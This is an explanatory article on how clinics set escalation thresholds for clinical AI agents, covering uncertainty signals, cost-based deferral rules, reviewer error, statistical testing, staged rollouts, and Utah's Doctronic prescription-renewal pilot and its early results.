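In the abdominal group, the agent sometimes had enough evidence but misread it. It diagnosed one patient's inflamed gallbladder as biliary colic, a milder problem, despite a high evidence score of 0.853. A check that doesn't take the diagnosis into account can't detect this kind of error. Four further runs all gave the right diagnosis, so using the answer those runs agreed on would have corrected the mistake.

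A good signal can show that an agent is too weak for a task, but it can't make the agent strong enough. None of the changes tested brought the multi-specialty group up to the required accuracy. Larger models raised accuracy in the top half to 81 and 86 per cent, which was still too low even when the researchers reduced the requirement to 90 per cent. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) found a similar limit for agents that answer questions from clinical databases. When wrong answers carried a high penalty, its gate let through almost no answers, right or wrong.

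The liver group's 98.9 per cent came from so few accepted cases that the required accuracy could not be confirmed in 72 per cent of the simulations. The agent also relied heavily on the radiologists. Removing their conclusions from the reports lowered accuracy in the top half to 94.5 per cent, and removing the imaging reports entirely lowered it to 84.6 per cent. With either change, all cases went to clinicians in nearly every simulation. Even with full reports, the agent was no more accurate overall than a search for cancer terms in the imaging text.

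The study did not take place in live care, and software played the patients in three of the four groups. The researchers registered the study in November 2026, after completing the analyses. The same small model acted as patient, doctor and evidence checker, and judged whether the diagnoses were right. A separate model agreed with its judgements in 99.5 per cent of the main benchmark. The study did not measure how long clinicians would need for the escalated half.

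Qiu and colleagues also recommend hiding the agent's diagnosis from the clinician who receives an escalated case. Almost all of the agent's errors are in escalated cases, and the trials with planted errors suggest that clinicians would follow some of them. The precaution is sensible, but they did not test it with clinicians.

### Conformal prediction

The scores described so far attach one number to one answer. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of possible answers, with a larger set indicating more doubt. The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent of the time.

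Suppose a clinic has 99 past cases with known diagnoses, and a model that gives each possible diagnosis a probability. For every case, the clinic looks up the probability the model gave to the diagnosis that turned out to be right. It then chooses the highest cutoff that 90 of the 99 reach, say 0.15. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15:

| | Appendicitis | Gastroenteritis | Kidney stone | Set |
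|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Appendicitis |
| Patient B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | All three |

The agent could continue with patient A and escalate patient B. The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the cutoff is based on the model's past performance. If the probabilities are poor, the sets get larger.

The promised accuracy applies to all patients taken together, not just to those the agent keeps. Suppose 60 of 100 patients get a single diagnosis, nine of them wrong, and the other 40 get larger sets of possible diagnoses, one of which misses the right answer. The sets are right 90 per cent of the time, as promised, but the agent is wrong in 15 per cent of the cases it completes. The method also assumes that new patients resemble the past cases, which may no longer hold after a new clinic joins or a new disease appears. An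 agent that writes free text has no fixed list of diagnoses to choose from, but Zheng and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 that adapt the method to language models.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

An agent can be uncertain because the case is ambiguous, meaning that the evidence fits several diagnoses and an experienced clinician would hesitate too. It can also be uncertain because it saw few such cases in training. More training would help with an unfamiliar case but not with an ambiguous one, which needs more information about the patient, if any exists.

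Ambiguity is easier to detect because the model's training data usually includes similar findings with different outcomes, so its probabilities are spread out and its answers vary when the question is repeated. Zhang and colleagues describe a patient with a urinary infection whose urine test was missing from the record, and the agent's diagnosis changed from run to run. Another patient had the classic symptoms of early appendicitis but a normal scan. The agent's diagnosis was correct, but its probability and the agreement between runs were lower than usual, as they should be in an ambiguous case.

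A model may not have learned to recognize an unfamiliar case as uncertain. Because every run relies on the same training, each one can match the patient to the same nearest familiar pattern. In one case Zhang and colleagues reviewed, the agent consistently attributed a patient's high calcium to multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the cause was an overactive parathyroid gland. In Qiu and colleagues' liver study, five runs often repeated the same wrong diagnosis after the imaging conclusions were removed. It isn't certain that a gap in the training examples caused these errors, but they show why agreement between runs can't rule out such a gap.

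Some unfamiliar cases do produce disagreement between runs. In the multi-specialty group, all five runs failed on 31 patients, and for 23 of these the agent gave five different wrong diagnoses. One patient had tuberculosis of the nervous system. Three runs found the positive test for it and still named three other diseases. A rule that escalates cases when runs disagree would catch such a patient but miss a mistake that the runs repeat.

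To detect unfamiliar cases more directly, the system has to compare the patient with the data used to develop it instead of relying on the model's confidence. Qi and colleagues include checks for unfamiliar inputs among an agent's first steps. The sepsis system COMPOSER gives no prediction for unfamiliar patients. A simple version for the renewal agent could flag any drug, age group or combination of conditions that was rare in its validation cases. This would still miss an unusual patient whose recorded data all look ordinary.

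The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. If a case is ambiguous because a fact is missing, the agent should ask for the fact or request the test that would supply it, then score the case again. If the case is still ambiguous, the agent should pass it to a clinician, along with the findings that point each way. The clinical audit task in *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this distinction by letting agents answer yes, no, "Lack of Data" or "Medically Ambiguous". A clinic could route cases with the last two answers differently.

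The agent should hand an unfamiliar case to a clinician immediately, because if it gets the case wrong, trying again may only repeat the mistake. If the clinic sees several similar patients, it should add the whole category to its exclusion rules until it has tested the agent on enough such cases.

### When the clinician is more likely to be right

All of these signals estimate whether the agent is wrong, but escalation helps only if the clinician is more likely to be right than the agent. In the sepsis study mentioned earlier, physicians without AI advice chose an optimal treatment less than half the time, so handing them every uncertain case would not have made those cases safe.

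Learning to defer adds a model of the clinician. The system estimates both chances of being right and escalates if the difference is worth the cost of a review:

Escalate if P(clinician right) − P(agent right) > cost of review

Suppose the agent is right in 80 per cent of one type of case and clinicians are right in 78 per cent. In a second type, the agent is right in 93 per cent and clinicians in 99 per cent. Suppose also that review is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than two percentage points. A confidence threshold of 0.90 would make the wrong choice for both types, escalating the first and leaving the second to the agent. Learning to defer would escalate only the second.

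Madras, Pitassi and Zemel set out this idea in 2018. The best-known medical version is CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023 for software that reads medical images. CoDoC used the AI's scores, clinicians' opinions and true outcomes for past scans to learn at which scores the AI was more or less reliable than the clinicians. On recorded UK breast-screening data, it reduced false positives by 25 per cent compared with the usual two readers, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66 per cent.

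In newer work, Chatrath and colleagues evaluated each agent and its reviewers as one system. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which each agent gave a verdict and a stated confidence. For each system, they looked for the policy that required the least clinician review to reach a set combined reliability, then checked it on new cases. Two systems had almost the same accuracy alone, 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To reach 76 per cent, the first needed clinicians to review 39.2 per cent of its cases and the second only 29.6 per cent. Choosing by accuracy alone would have favoured the system that needed about a third more review.

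Learning to defer requires data that most clinics don't have. Someone must record what clinicians decide on the same cases as the agent, including easy ones that the agent would normally complete, and establish the right answer for each. The clinicians must also decide without seeing the agent's proposal. Otherwise, their accuracy will partly reflect the agent's, and estimates of how much an independent opinion would add will be wrong. Even good data measure clinicians' accuracy only under the conditions in which the data were recorded. A physician who is right 99 per cent of the time with ten escalated cases a day may do worse with sixty, so an escalation rule that sends her more cases can lower the accuracy on which the rule was based.

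## How is an escalation threshold calculated?

A clinic can calculate an escalation threshold by weighing the risk that the agent completes a case wrongly and harms the patient against the time a clinician would spend on an escalated case that the agent may have handled correctly. The threshold is the probability of the agent being right at which completing the case and escalating it are equally bad.

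Before clinical AI existed, Chow (1957) studied character-recognition machines and assigned weights to their errors, rejections and correct readings. His later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), describes the best rule for deciding when a machine should reject an input (for a clinical agent, escalate it) instead of guessing.

### Weighing an error against a review

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's output is right, *L* the harm of an error and *r* the cost of a review, with *L* and *r* in the same unit. Completing the case without review has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*. If reviewers catch every error, escalating costs only *r*. The agent should therefore escalate when:

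(1 − *p*) × *L* > *r*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *r* / *L*

Suppose the invented clinic judges a wrong renewal to be 50 times as bad as one physician review. The threshold is then 1 − 1/50, or 0.98. For cases right at the threshold, a physician has to read an average of 50 to find one error.

Many clinics will struggle to put a number on *L*. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative that does not need this number. The clinic sets a maximum error rate for the cases the system completes, then chooses the threshold that lets the system complete as many as possible. Qiu and colleagues used this approach when they required 95 per cent accuracy among accepted cases. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) covers a third approach, which limits the share of cases the system may pass to staff. This suits a clinic whose main constraint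 is how fast staff can review cases.

Both alternatives still involve a value judgement. A clinic that escalates only cases with confidence below 0.95 in effect treats one error as being as bad as 20 reviews.

### When reviewers miss errors

Reviewers do not catch everything. Let *m* be the share of the agent's errors that they miss, which is the over-reliance rate among escalated cases. Escalating now costs *r* and still leaves an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *m* × *L*. It is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the review:

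(1 − *p*) × (1 − *m*) × *L* > *r*

Threshold: *p* = 1 − *r* / ((1 − *m*) × *L*)

With *r* = 1 and *L* = 50, the threshold is 0.98 if reviewers miss nothing, about 0.967 if they miss 40 per cent of errors and 0.90 if they miss 80 per cent. The more errors reviewers miss, the more cases the agent should complete alone. This is because each review prevents less harm while *r* stays the same, not because the agent is safer.

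However, lowering the threshold is a poor response to weak review. Suppose the clinic escalates 300 renewals a month, 30 of them wrong, and physicians miss 12 of the 30. Fifty of the 300 have a probability of being correct between 0.967 and 0.98, with an average of 0.973. Lowering the threshold from 0.98 to 0.967 would let the agent complete those 50 itself, saving 50 units of review time but adding about 40 units of harm, a net gain of 10. Improving review so that physicians missed only six of the 30 errors would avoid 300 units of harm. This would be worthwhile even if each review took 50% longer, which would add 150 units of review time.

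*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation with environmental data. Without any review, the system was right in 92.7 per cent of cases. Escalating to reviewers with 95 per cent accuracy raised this to 93.6 per cent, but escalating to reviewers with 90 per cent accuracy lowered it to 91.3 per cent. When reviewers were only 70 per cent accurate, adjusting the rule for their accuracy cut the total cost by about a fifth, but overall accuracy was still only 84.2 per cent.

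### What the rule assumes

The rule treats *p* as a true probability. If the agent's scores run two percentage points too high, a case scored 0.98 is right only 96 per cent of the time, and the expected harm of completing it is 2 units, compared with 1 unit for a review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that the expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction. Calibration matters most near the threshold because Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold *p* falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. A clinic with a threshold of 0.98 should check how often cases scored between about 0.96 and 0.99 are right, but need not check whether a score of 0.60 really means 0.70.

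The probability also has to refer to the whole case. If an agent takes five steps, each right 99 per cent of the time, and errors in different steps are independent, all five are right only 95 per cent of the time. An agent that compared each step's probability with a threshold of 0.98 would complete a case that it should escalate.

Ordinary software can compare a score with a threshold correctly every time, so the clinic has little reason to tell the agent the costs and let it decide whether to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models make this decision on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. They told the models the accuracy to expect on each type of case and found the expected accuracy at which each one escalated half the time. It ranged from 53 per cent to over 100 per cent, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it. Telling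 one model, Qwen3.5-9B, that an error cost four times as much as escalating increased how often it made the lower-cost choice only from 62.0 to 63.9 per cent of cases. With extended reasoning as well, it reached 78.8 per cent.

Another assumption is that reviewers never turn a right output into a wrong one. In the invented clinic's review of 1,000 renewals, physicians signed 20 wrong drafts and also overrode 40 right ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a version of the rule that covers both kinds of mistake, where *e* is the share of all reviewed items that are still wrong after review:

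Threshold: *p* = 1 − *e* − *r* / *L*

If all 40 overrides led to errors as harmful as a wrong renewal, *e* would be 60 of 1,000 and the threshold would be 0.92. The rule that counts only missed errors gives 0.975. Most mistaken overrides probably do less harm than a wrong renewal, so the best threshold for this clinic is between 0.92 and 0.975.

There is good reason to measure reviewers' errors instead of assuming they make none. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), six clinicians graded the urgency of readings from patients monitored at home. When they regraded 20 of their own cases, they gave the same grade 75.8 per cent of the time on average, with individual figures from 55 to 95 per cent. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 59.7 per cent of cases. Disagreeing about urgency is not the same as missing an error, but when two clinicians grade the same case differently, at least one of them must be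 wrong.

### When staff time runs out

The cost rule may escalate more cases than the clinic has time to review. Suppose 90 requests a day fall below 0.98 and physicians can review 60. The clinic should review the 60 with the highest values of (1 − *p*) × (1 − *m*) × *L*, the expected harm that review prevents. If *m* and *L* are the same for every case, this amounts to lowering the threshold, say to 0.96. If reviewers miss nothing, each skipped review would have prevented between 1 and 2 units of expected harm at a cost of 1. The clinic can use the difference to argue for more staff.

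The limit applies to each day separately. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) notes that balancing a workload over a month isn't the same as balancing it daily. If the limit is 60 requests a day and the agent escalates 100 on Monday and 20 on Friday, the average is 60, but physicians still get 40 too many on Monday.

Queues form even when the daily total fits, because cases arrive at irregular times. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review begins:

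Wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*) / 2 × average review time

Here *ρ* is the share of the reviewer's time that is taken up, and *v* measures how much review times vary. With *v* = 1, the middle term drops out. For one physician whose reviews take three minutes on average, the formula gives:

| Escalations per hour | Share of time taken up | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
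| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |

When cases rise from 16 to 19 an hour, the wait becomes almost five times as long. At 20 an hour, it grows without limit.

A physician with a long queue may also spend less time on each case and so miss more errors. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the chance that an error survives review falls quickly during the first minutes and then levels off. Written as the share of errors missed after *t* minutes, their equation becomes:

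*m* = *m*₀ + (1 − *m*₀) × e^(−*kt*)

*m*₀ is the share of errors that no amount of review would catch, and *k* is the reviewer's skill. If *m*₀ is 10 per cent and *k* is 0.5 (both invented values), a physician misses 30 per cent of errors in three-minute reviews and 53 per cent in 90-second reviews.

Escalating more cases can let more errors through. Suppose a physician has an hour to review 20 escalated cases, six of them wrong. At three minutes per case, she misses 1.8 errors on average. A stricter threshold then sends her 20 more cases, only one of which is wrong. She now has 90 seconds per case and misses 3.7 of the seven errors on average. Under the looser threshold, only 2.8 errors would have reached patients: the 1.8 she missed and the one in a case the agent completed by itself. The equation behind these miss rates comes from a theoretical model of office work in general, so a clinic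 would have to measure how its own miss rate changes with workload.

Some researchers therefore propose thresholds that change with the queue. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), a study of online content moderation, weighs the benefit of reviewing each post against the delay it causes for the others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) likewise treats the downside of handing off a case as dependent on the state of the queue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also accounts for reviewers tiring over a session. Its method outperformed those that assume constant accuracy, but the reviewers were simulated.

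These methods suit medicine poorly if they lead the agent to complete a doubtful prescription because the physicians are busy. A non-urgent renewal can usually wait until the next morning, and the agent can accept fewer new requests until the queue shortens. Cases escalated by a fixed rule, such as those with a red-flag symptom, should reach a clinician however long the queue is.

### The reliability of agent and reviewers together

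The cost rule deals with one case at a time, but a clinic also needs to know how often patients end up with the right decision overall. In their READY framework, Chatrath and colleagues calculate this as:

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Combined reliability is *R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*, where *c* is the share of cases the agent completes on its own, *a* is the share of those it gets right, and *h* is the share of escalated cases that are right after review. If an agent completes 70 per cent of cases and gets 98 per cent of them right, and reviewers get 90 per cent of the rest right, *R* is 0.686 + 0.27, or 95.6 per cent.

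The formula accounts for the result mentioned earlier, in which two agents with almost equal accuracy needed different amounts of review on clinical audits. The agents were built on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. The share right among completed cases is worked out here from the other figures:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right if it completed every case | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Escalated | 29.6% | 39.2% |
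| Right among completed cases | 84% | 78% |
| Combined reliability | 85.6% | 82.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so it escalated fewer cases and was still right more often on the rest.

No clinician reviewed the escalated audits in this study, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 per cent right. Since *R* is an average of *a* and *h*, and *a* stayed below 90 per cent at every threshold, *R* could not exceed 90 per cent under any policy. A hospital that wanted 95 per cent couldn't reach it by changing the threshold. When the researchers lowered the assumed figure to 80 per cent, the average share of cases that needed review rose from 53 to 76 per cent, and many policies met their target only by escalating every case.

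The break-even figure for each agent is the percentage of escalated cases that reviewers would have to get right for the agent to reach the target of 76 per cent. It is 67.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 80.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. A clinic that hasn't measured *h* yet can check a sample of reviewed cases to see whether its physicians are safely above this figure.

A clinic shouldn't base *h* on physicians' accuracy on ordinary cases. A good threshold escalates harder cases, so *h* may fall as the threshold gets better at finding them. The review rate also depends on how success is defined. It rose from an average of 53 per cent to about 70 per cent when Chatrath and colleagues also required the agent to have followed a sound process. *R* gives trivial and fatal errors equal weight, so a clinic still needs the cost rule or a separate limit on severe errors.

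### How many test cases are enough?

A threshold that performs well on a small sample may have done so by chance. Suppose the clinic wants at least 95 per cent of the renewals its agent completes to be right. Reviewers find that 49 of 50 completed renewals were right in one test, and 196 of 200 in another. Both are 98 per cent, but the larger test is much stronger evidence that the threshold meets the clinic's target.

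The clinic can allow for this by comparing its target with a lower confidence bound instead of the observed percentage. The one-sided 95 per cent Wilson lower bound is a common choice. For an observed share *s* in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.645, it is:

Lower bound = [*s* + *z*²/(2*n*) − *z* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Right | Observed | Lower bound | Meets the 95% target? |
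|---|---|---|---|
| 49 of 50 | 98% | 91.5% | No |
| 196 of 200 | 98% | 95.6% | Yes |

If the clinic repeated the test many times, the bound would exceed the true share about one time in 20. Qiu and colleagues' margin for chance serves the same purpose.

High targets need large samples even when the agent makes no errors. By the Wilson bound, it takes 52 completed cases without an error to support a target of 95 per cent, and 268 to support 99 per cent. Escalated cases don't count towards these numbers, so an agent with an autonomous share of 70 per cent would have to handle about 286 requests to complete 200.

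Chatrath and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is slightly stricter and would give 90.9 and 95.5 per cent in the example. One of their agents, GLM-5.2, escalated only 10.9 per cent of cases and had a combined reliability of 76.2 per cent, just above the target of 76, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5 per cent.

Both bounds assume that the cases are independent. Five runs of the agent on one request are not independent cases, and 200 renewals from 40 patients provide less information than 200 renewals from 200 patients. Chatrath and colleagues recommend keeping each patient's cases together in the calculation.

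### Choosing on one sample and testing on another

A clinic that tries many thresholds on the same cases and keeps the best one will overestimate how well that threshold works. Suppose it tries 20 thresholds that are all slightly too loose, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If these chances were independent, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one threshold passed. Thresholds tested on the same cases tend to pass or fail together, so the real chance is lower, but still more than 5 per cent.

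The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it unchanged on another. Chatrath and colleagues divided their audits at random into two halves of 375. On the first half, they chose the threshold that needed the least review while exceeding the target by five percentage points. They then tested it on the second half, and repeated this for every agent at 31 targets. With the five-point margin, 95 per cent of the chosen policies met the target on the second half, compared with 46 per cent without the margin.

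The margin adds review time because a more cautious threshold escalates more cases. GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points to pass, which would have raised its review share from 10.9 to 32.0 per cent. For some agents, there are also few thresholds to choose from. Gemini-3.1-Pro produced only five different confidence values, and none of the available cutoffs met the target plus the margin, so every case had to go to review.

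If the threshold fails the test, the clinic must test any adjusted threshold on a new sample of cases, because the original cases will have influenced the adjustment. Any later change to a threshold in use also needs testing on a new sample.

### Different thresholds for different actions and patients

The harm of an error varies with the action, and the threshold should vary with it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection can differ from case to case. With reviewers who miss nothing and a review cost of 1, invented values of *L* give:

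| Renewal | *L* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hay fever tablets | 5 | 0.80 |
| Sertraline | 50 | 0.98 |
| A blood thinner | 500 | 0.998 |

A single threshold of 0.98 would send physicians too many renewals of hay fever tablets and let through too many doubtful renewals of blood thinners. The clinic would need 1,351 completed renewals without an error to show that an agent is right even 99.8 per cent of the time. Until it has that evidence, escalating every blood thinner renewal is easier to defend than escalating by score.

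The same confidence score can also correspond to different levels of accuracy for different outputs. In the audits, agents' stated confidence averaged 89.4 per cent for yes answers and 89.1 per cent for no answers, but 85.6 per cent of the yes answers were right, compared with 65.7 per cent of the no answers. One threshold for both would let through many more wrong noes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best results when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

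Patient groups can differ in the same way. Suppose that, among the 200 completed renewals in the clinic's successful test, the decision was right for 159 of 160 patients under 65 and 37 of 40 older patients. The test passes at 98 per cent overall, but the older patients' figure is 92.5 per cent, with a lower bound of about 83 per cent. The clinic could recalibrate older patients' scores or set a stricter threshold for them. A stricter threshold would make older patients wait longer for their renewals and give their physicians more to review.

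Each extra threshold needs its own test. Even with no errors, four groups would each need at least 52 completed cases to support a target of 95 per cent, or 208 in all. A small clinic can't test every combination of drug, age and illness this way. It can set separate thresholds for the few groups where errors are most harmful or scores least reliable, and escalate every case in a group too small to test.

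## How does a staged rollout work, and what has Utah's pilot shown?

A threshold that worked on past cases can still fail on live ones. Real patients may answer the agent's questions less fully than simulated patients do, and clinicians may react unexpectedly to its proposals. In a staged rollout, a clinic limits the harm from such failures by giving the agent more authority only after it has performed well at its current level.

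A full rollout has four stages. The first is a silent trial, in which the agent runs on live cases but the staff treating the patients never see its output.

| Stage | What can stop a wrong renewal | What the clinic can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The agent has no effect on care | The agent's errors and escalations, compared with decisions physicians made without it |
| Review before each action | The reviewing physician | Overrides, acceptances and review time |
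| Review of every action afterwards | A pharmacist or the patient | Errors that get past everyone else |
| Review of a sample | A pharmacist or the patient | Large changes in the error rate |

### What the clinic learns at each stage

The silent trial gives the fairest comparison between the agent and the physicians, because neither influences the other. It also records what physicians decide on easy cases, which the clinic needs to teach the agent when to defer.

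A silent trial can expose problems that earlier tests missed. In 2022, Kwong and colleagues described a silent trial of a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. In development, the model scored a randomly chosen obstructed case above an unobstructed one about 90 per cent of the time. In the silent trial, the figure was 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After the researchers dealt with these changes, the figure rose to between 85 and 91 per cent.

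That model only had to read scans. An agent that questions patients can't be hidden from them, but the clinic could let it take the history and hide only its decision, while physicians read the same answers and make their own decisions. The physicians would also miss anything left out of the history, such as the forgotten tramadol, so they would also need to question some of the patients themselves.

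The clinic can measure reliance only once physicians start reviewing the agent's drafts, because before then they do not see its output. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early live studies of clinical AI, covers this stage. It recommends reporting how often users agreed with the system and why they departed from it, what errors occurred, how users' performance changed with practice, and whether the system changed during the study. It does not specify what results would justify giving a system more authority.

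During this stage, a clinic can easily credit the agent alone for results that also depend on the physicians reviewing its drafts. Harm to patients may be rare partly because the physicians catch most of the wrong drafts.

Once physicians review renewals only after they are issued, the delay before each review matters. A physician who reads a renewal the same evening may be able to call the patient before he takes a second tablet, but after a week he may have taken seven. The clinic also starts to learn how often pharmacists and patients catch errors themselves.

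Sampling takes the least work, but it also provides the least information about the agent's errors. If the agent completes 1,000 renewals a month and physicians read 5 per cent of them, they see 50. They would probably notice if the error rate rose to 10 per cent, but not if it rose from 0.3 to 1 per cent.

### What a perfect record can prove

Suppose physicians check the first 250 renewals that the agent recommends and find no errors. The agent may still make some, because a short run can be lucky. If it gets a share *q* of renewals wrong and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* renewals is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The upper 95 per cent limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

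*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large samples this is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

| Renewals without an error | Upper 95% limit | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 1 in 17 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1 in 84 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 in 334 |

An agent that made no errors in 250 renewals could still have an error rate as high as 1.2 per cent, or about one in 84. At that rate, it would get about 240 renewals wrong if it handled 20,000 a year. A single error among the 250 would raise the upper limit to 1.9 per cent. These limits are one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds, whereas the earlier figures for the invented clinic used Wilson bounds.

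The upper limit on the error rate is often higher. Escalated requests don't count, so if the agent recommends renewal in 72 per cent of 250 requests, the sample is only 180 and the limit is 1.7 per cent. If reviewers notice only 60 per cent of wrong renewals, finding none in 250 renewals is compatible with an error rate as high as 2 per cent.

### When to move forward or back

The clinic should write its rules for moving between stages before it sees any results, because a team that has waited months for the next stage will be tempted to explain away an error. If it decides that no more than 1 per cent of completed renewals may be seriously wrong, physicians must check 299 renewals without finding a serious error, or 473 if they find one. The clinic should also require acceptable rates of over-reliance and escalation, since an agent can avoid errors by escalating nearly everything.

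Returning the agent to an earlier stage should take less evidence than advancing it, because patients are at risk while the evidence builds up. The clinic could restore review before each action if it finds two serious errors in the first 100 renewals that the agent completes alone. This rule would restore review about 80 per cent of the time if the true rate of serious errors were 3 per cent, but only about 4 per cent of the time if it were 0.3 per cent. A single renewal that could have killed a patient should be enough to restore review, at least until the clinic knows the cause.

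The clinic should start counting again after a major change to the software, the threshold or the list of drugs. After a small change, it can return only the affected cases to the earlier stage.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah wrote three of these stages into its contract with Doctronic, the company whose agent renews prescriptions. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, is titled a draft, but all the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

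A patient proves his identity and sends a photograph of his pill bottle or an old label. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network for prescription data, and escalates the request if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

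In phase one, physicians review every decision before release, and in phase two they review every decision after release. In phase three, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

None of these phases is a silent trial. Doctronic cited, as evidence of the agent's ability, a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations that its two founders co-wrote. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2 per cent. Deciding what to do about a new complaint is a different task from checking whether a long-term drug is still safe, so the study provides little evidence of how often the agent would renew a prescription it should have escalated.

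The agreement lists benchmarks for phase one, including how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For phase two, it adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. It doesn't set a pass mark for any of these. The approval rate is also a risky target, because the company can raise it by loosening the escalation threshold.

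Utah's pilot must show "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state can also change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. The state hasn't published a figure for these decisions, so outsiders can't tell what result would lead to either one.

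### 250 patients, or 250 renewals in each drug class?

Published accounts differ on how long phase one lasts. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relies on a Politico report, gives the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) similarly gives 250 requests per group of medicines. The commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* instead gives the first 250 patients.

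The signed agreement shows that the count is by patient. It refers to the first 250 patients in both its description of the approval process and its definition of phase one, and has no separate count for each class. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the rule could have changed later, but neither account that describes a separate count for each class mentions an amendment.

Whether the 250 count applies to each drug class or to all drugs together matters because the list covers at least nine classes, including heart drugs, blood thinners and psychiatric drugs. Counting 250 renewals per class would require at least 2,250 reviews and would test each class separately. A single count of 250 patients across about 190 drugs averages between one and two patients per drug. Physicians could approve every renewal they review without reviewing any for some of the riskier drugs.

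Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on 10 per cent of cases, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. If each patient had one renewal and the review found no errors, a full review would put an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the error rate, compared with 3 per cent for a 10 per cent sample.

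### The first five months, per 100 requests

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months, all in phase one. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and that the first physician reviewer agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the first reviewer asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97 per cent of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians approved.

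The AI did not approve the other 28 per cent of cases. Physicians judged its caution appropriate in 69 per cent of these and excessive in 31 per cent.

These percentages have different bases, so they are easier to compare per 100 requests. The results also depend on whose judgement is the reference standard:

| Per 100 requests | First physician decides | Approval by either physician is enough |
|---|---|---|
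| Recommended for renewal and approved | 65.5 | 69.8 |
| Recommended for renewal but needed a clinician | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Escalated and needed a clinician | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Escalated unnecessarily | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Escalation precision | 69% | 69% |
| Escalation sensitivity | 75% | 90% |

By the first physician's judgement, 25.8 requests needed a clinician and the AI escalated 19.3 of them, a sensitivity of 75 per cent. If either physician's approval is enough, only 21.5 requests needed a clinician, and the sensitivity is 90 per cent.

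Neither figure is clearly right. A physician who asks for more information may only be more cautious than her colleagues, and according to the data sheet, the second physician usually thought the request unnecessary. But if a competent physician wants another fact before signing, the agent arguably should not complete the case alone.

### Second opinions only on disagreements

The 97 per cent agreement rate is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. The second opinion could only raise the rate, by turning disagreements into agreements. Nobody looked for renewals that the first physician had approved but a colleague would have questioned.

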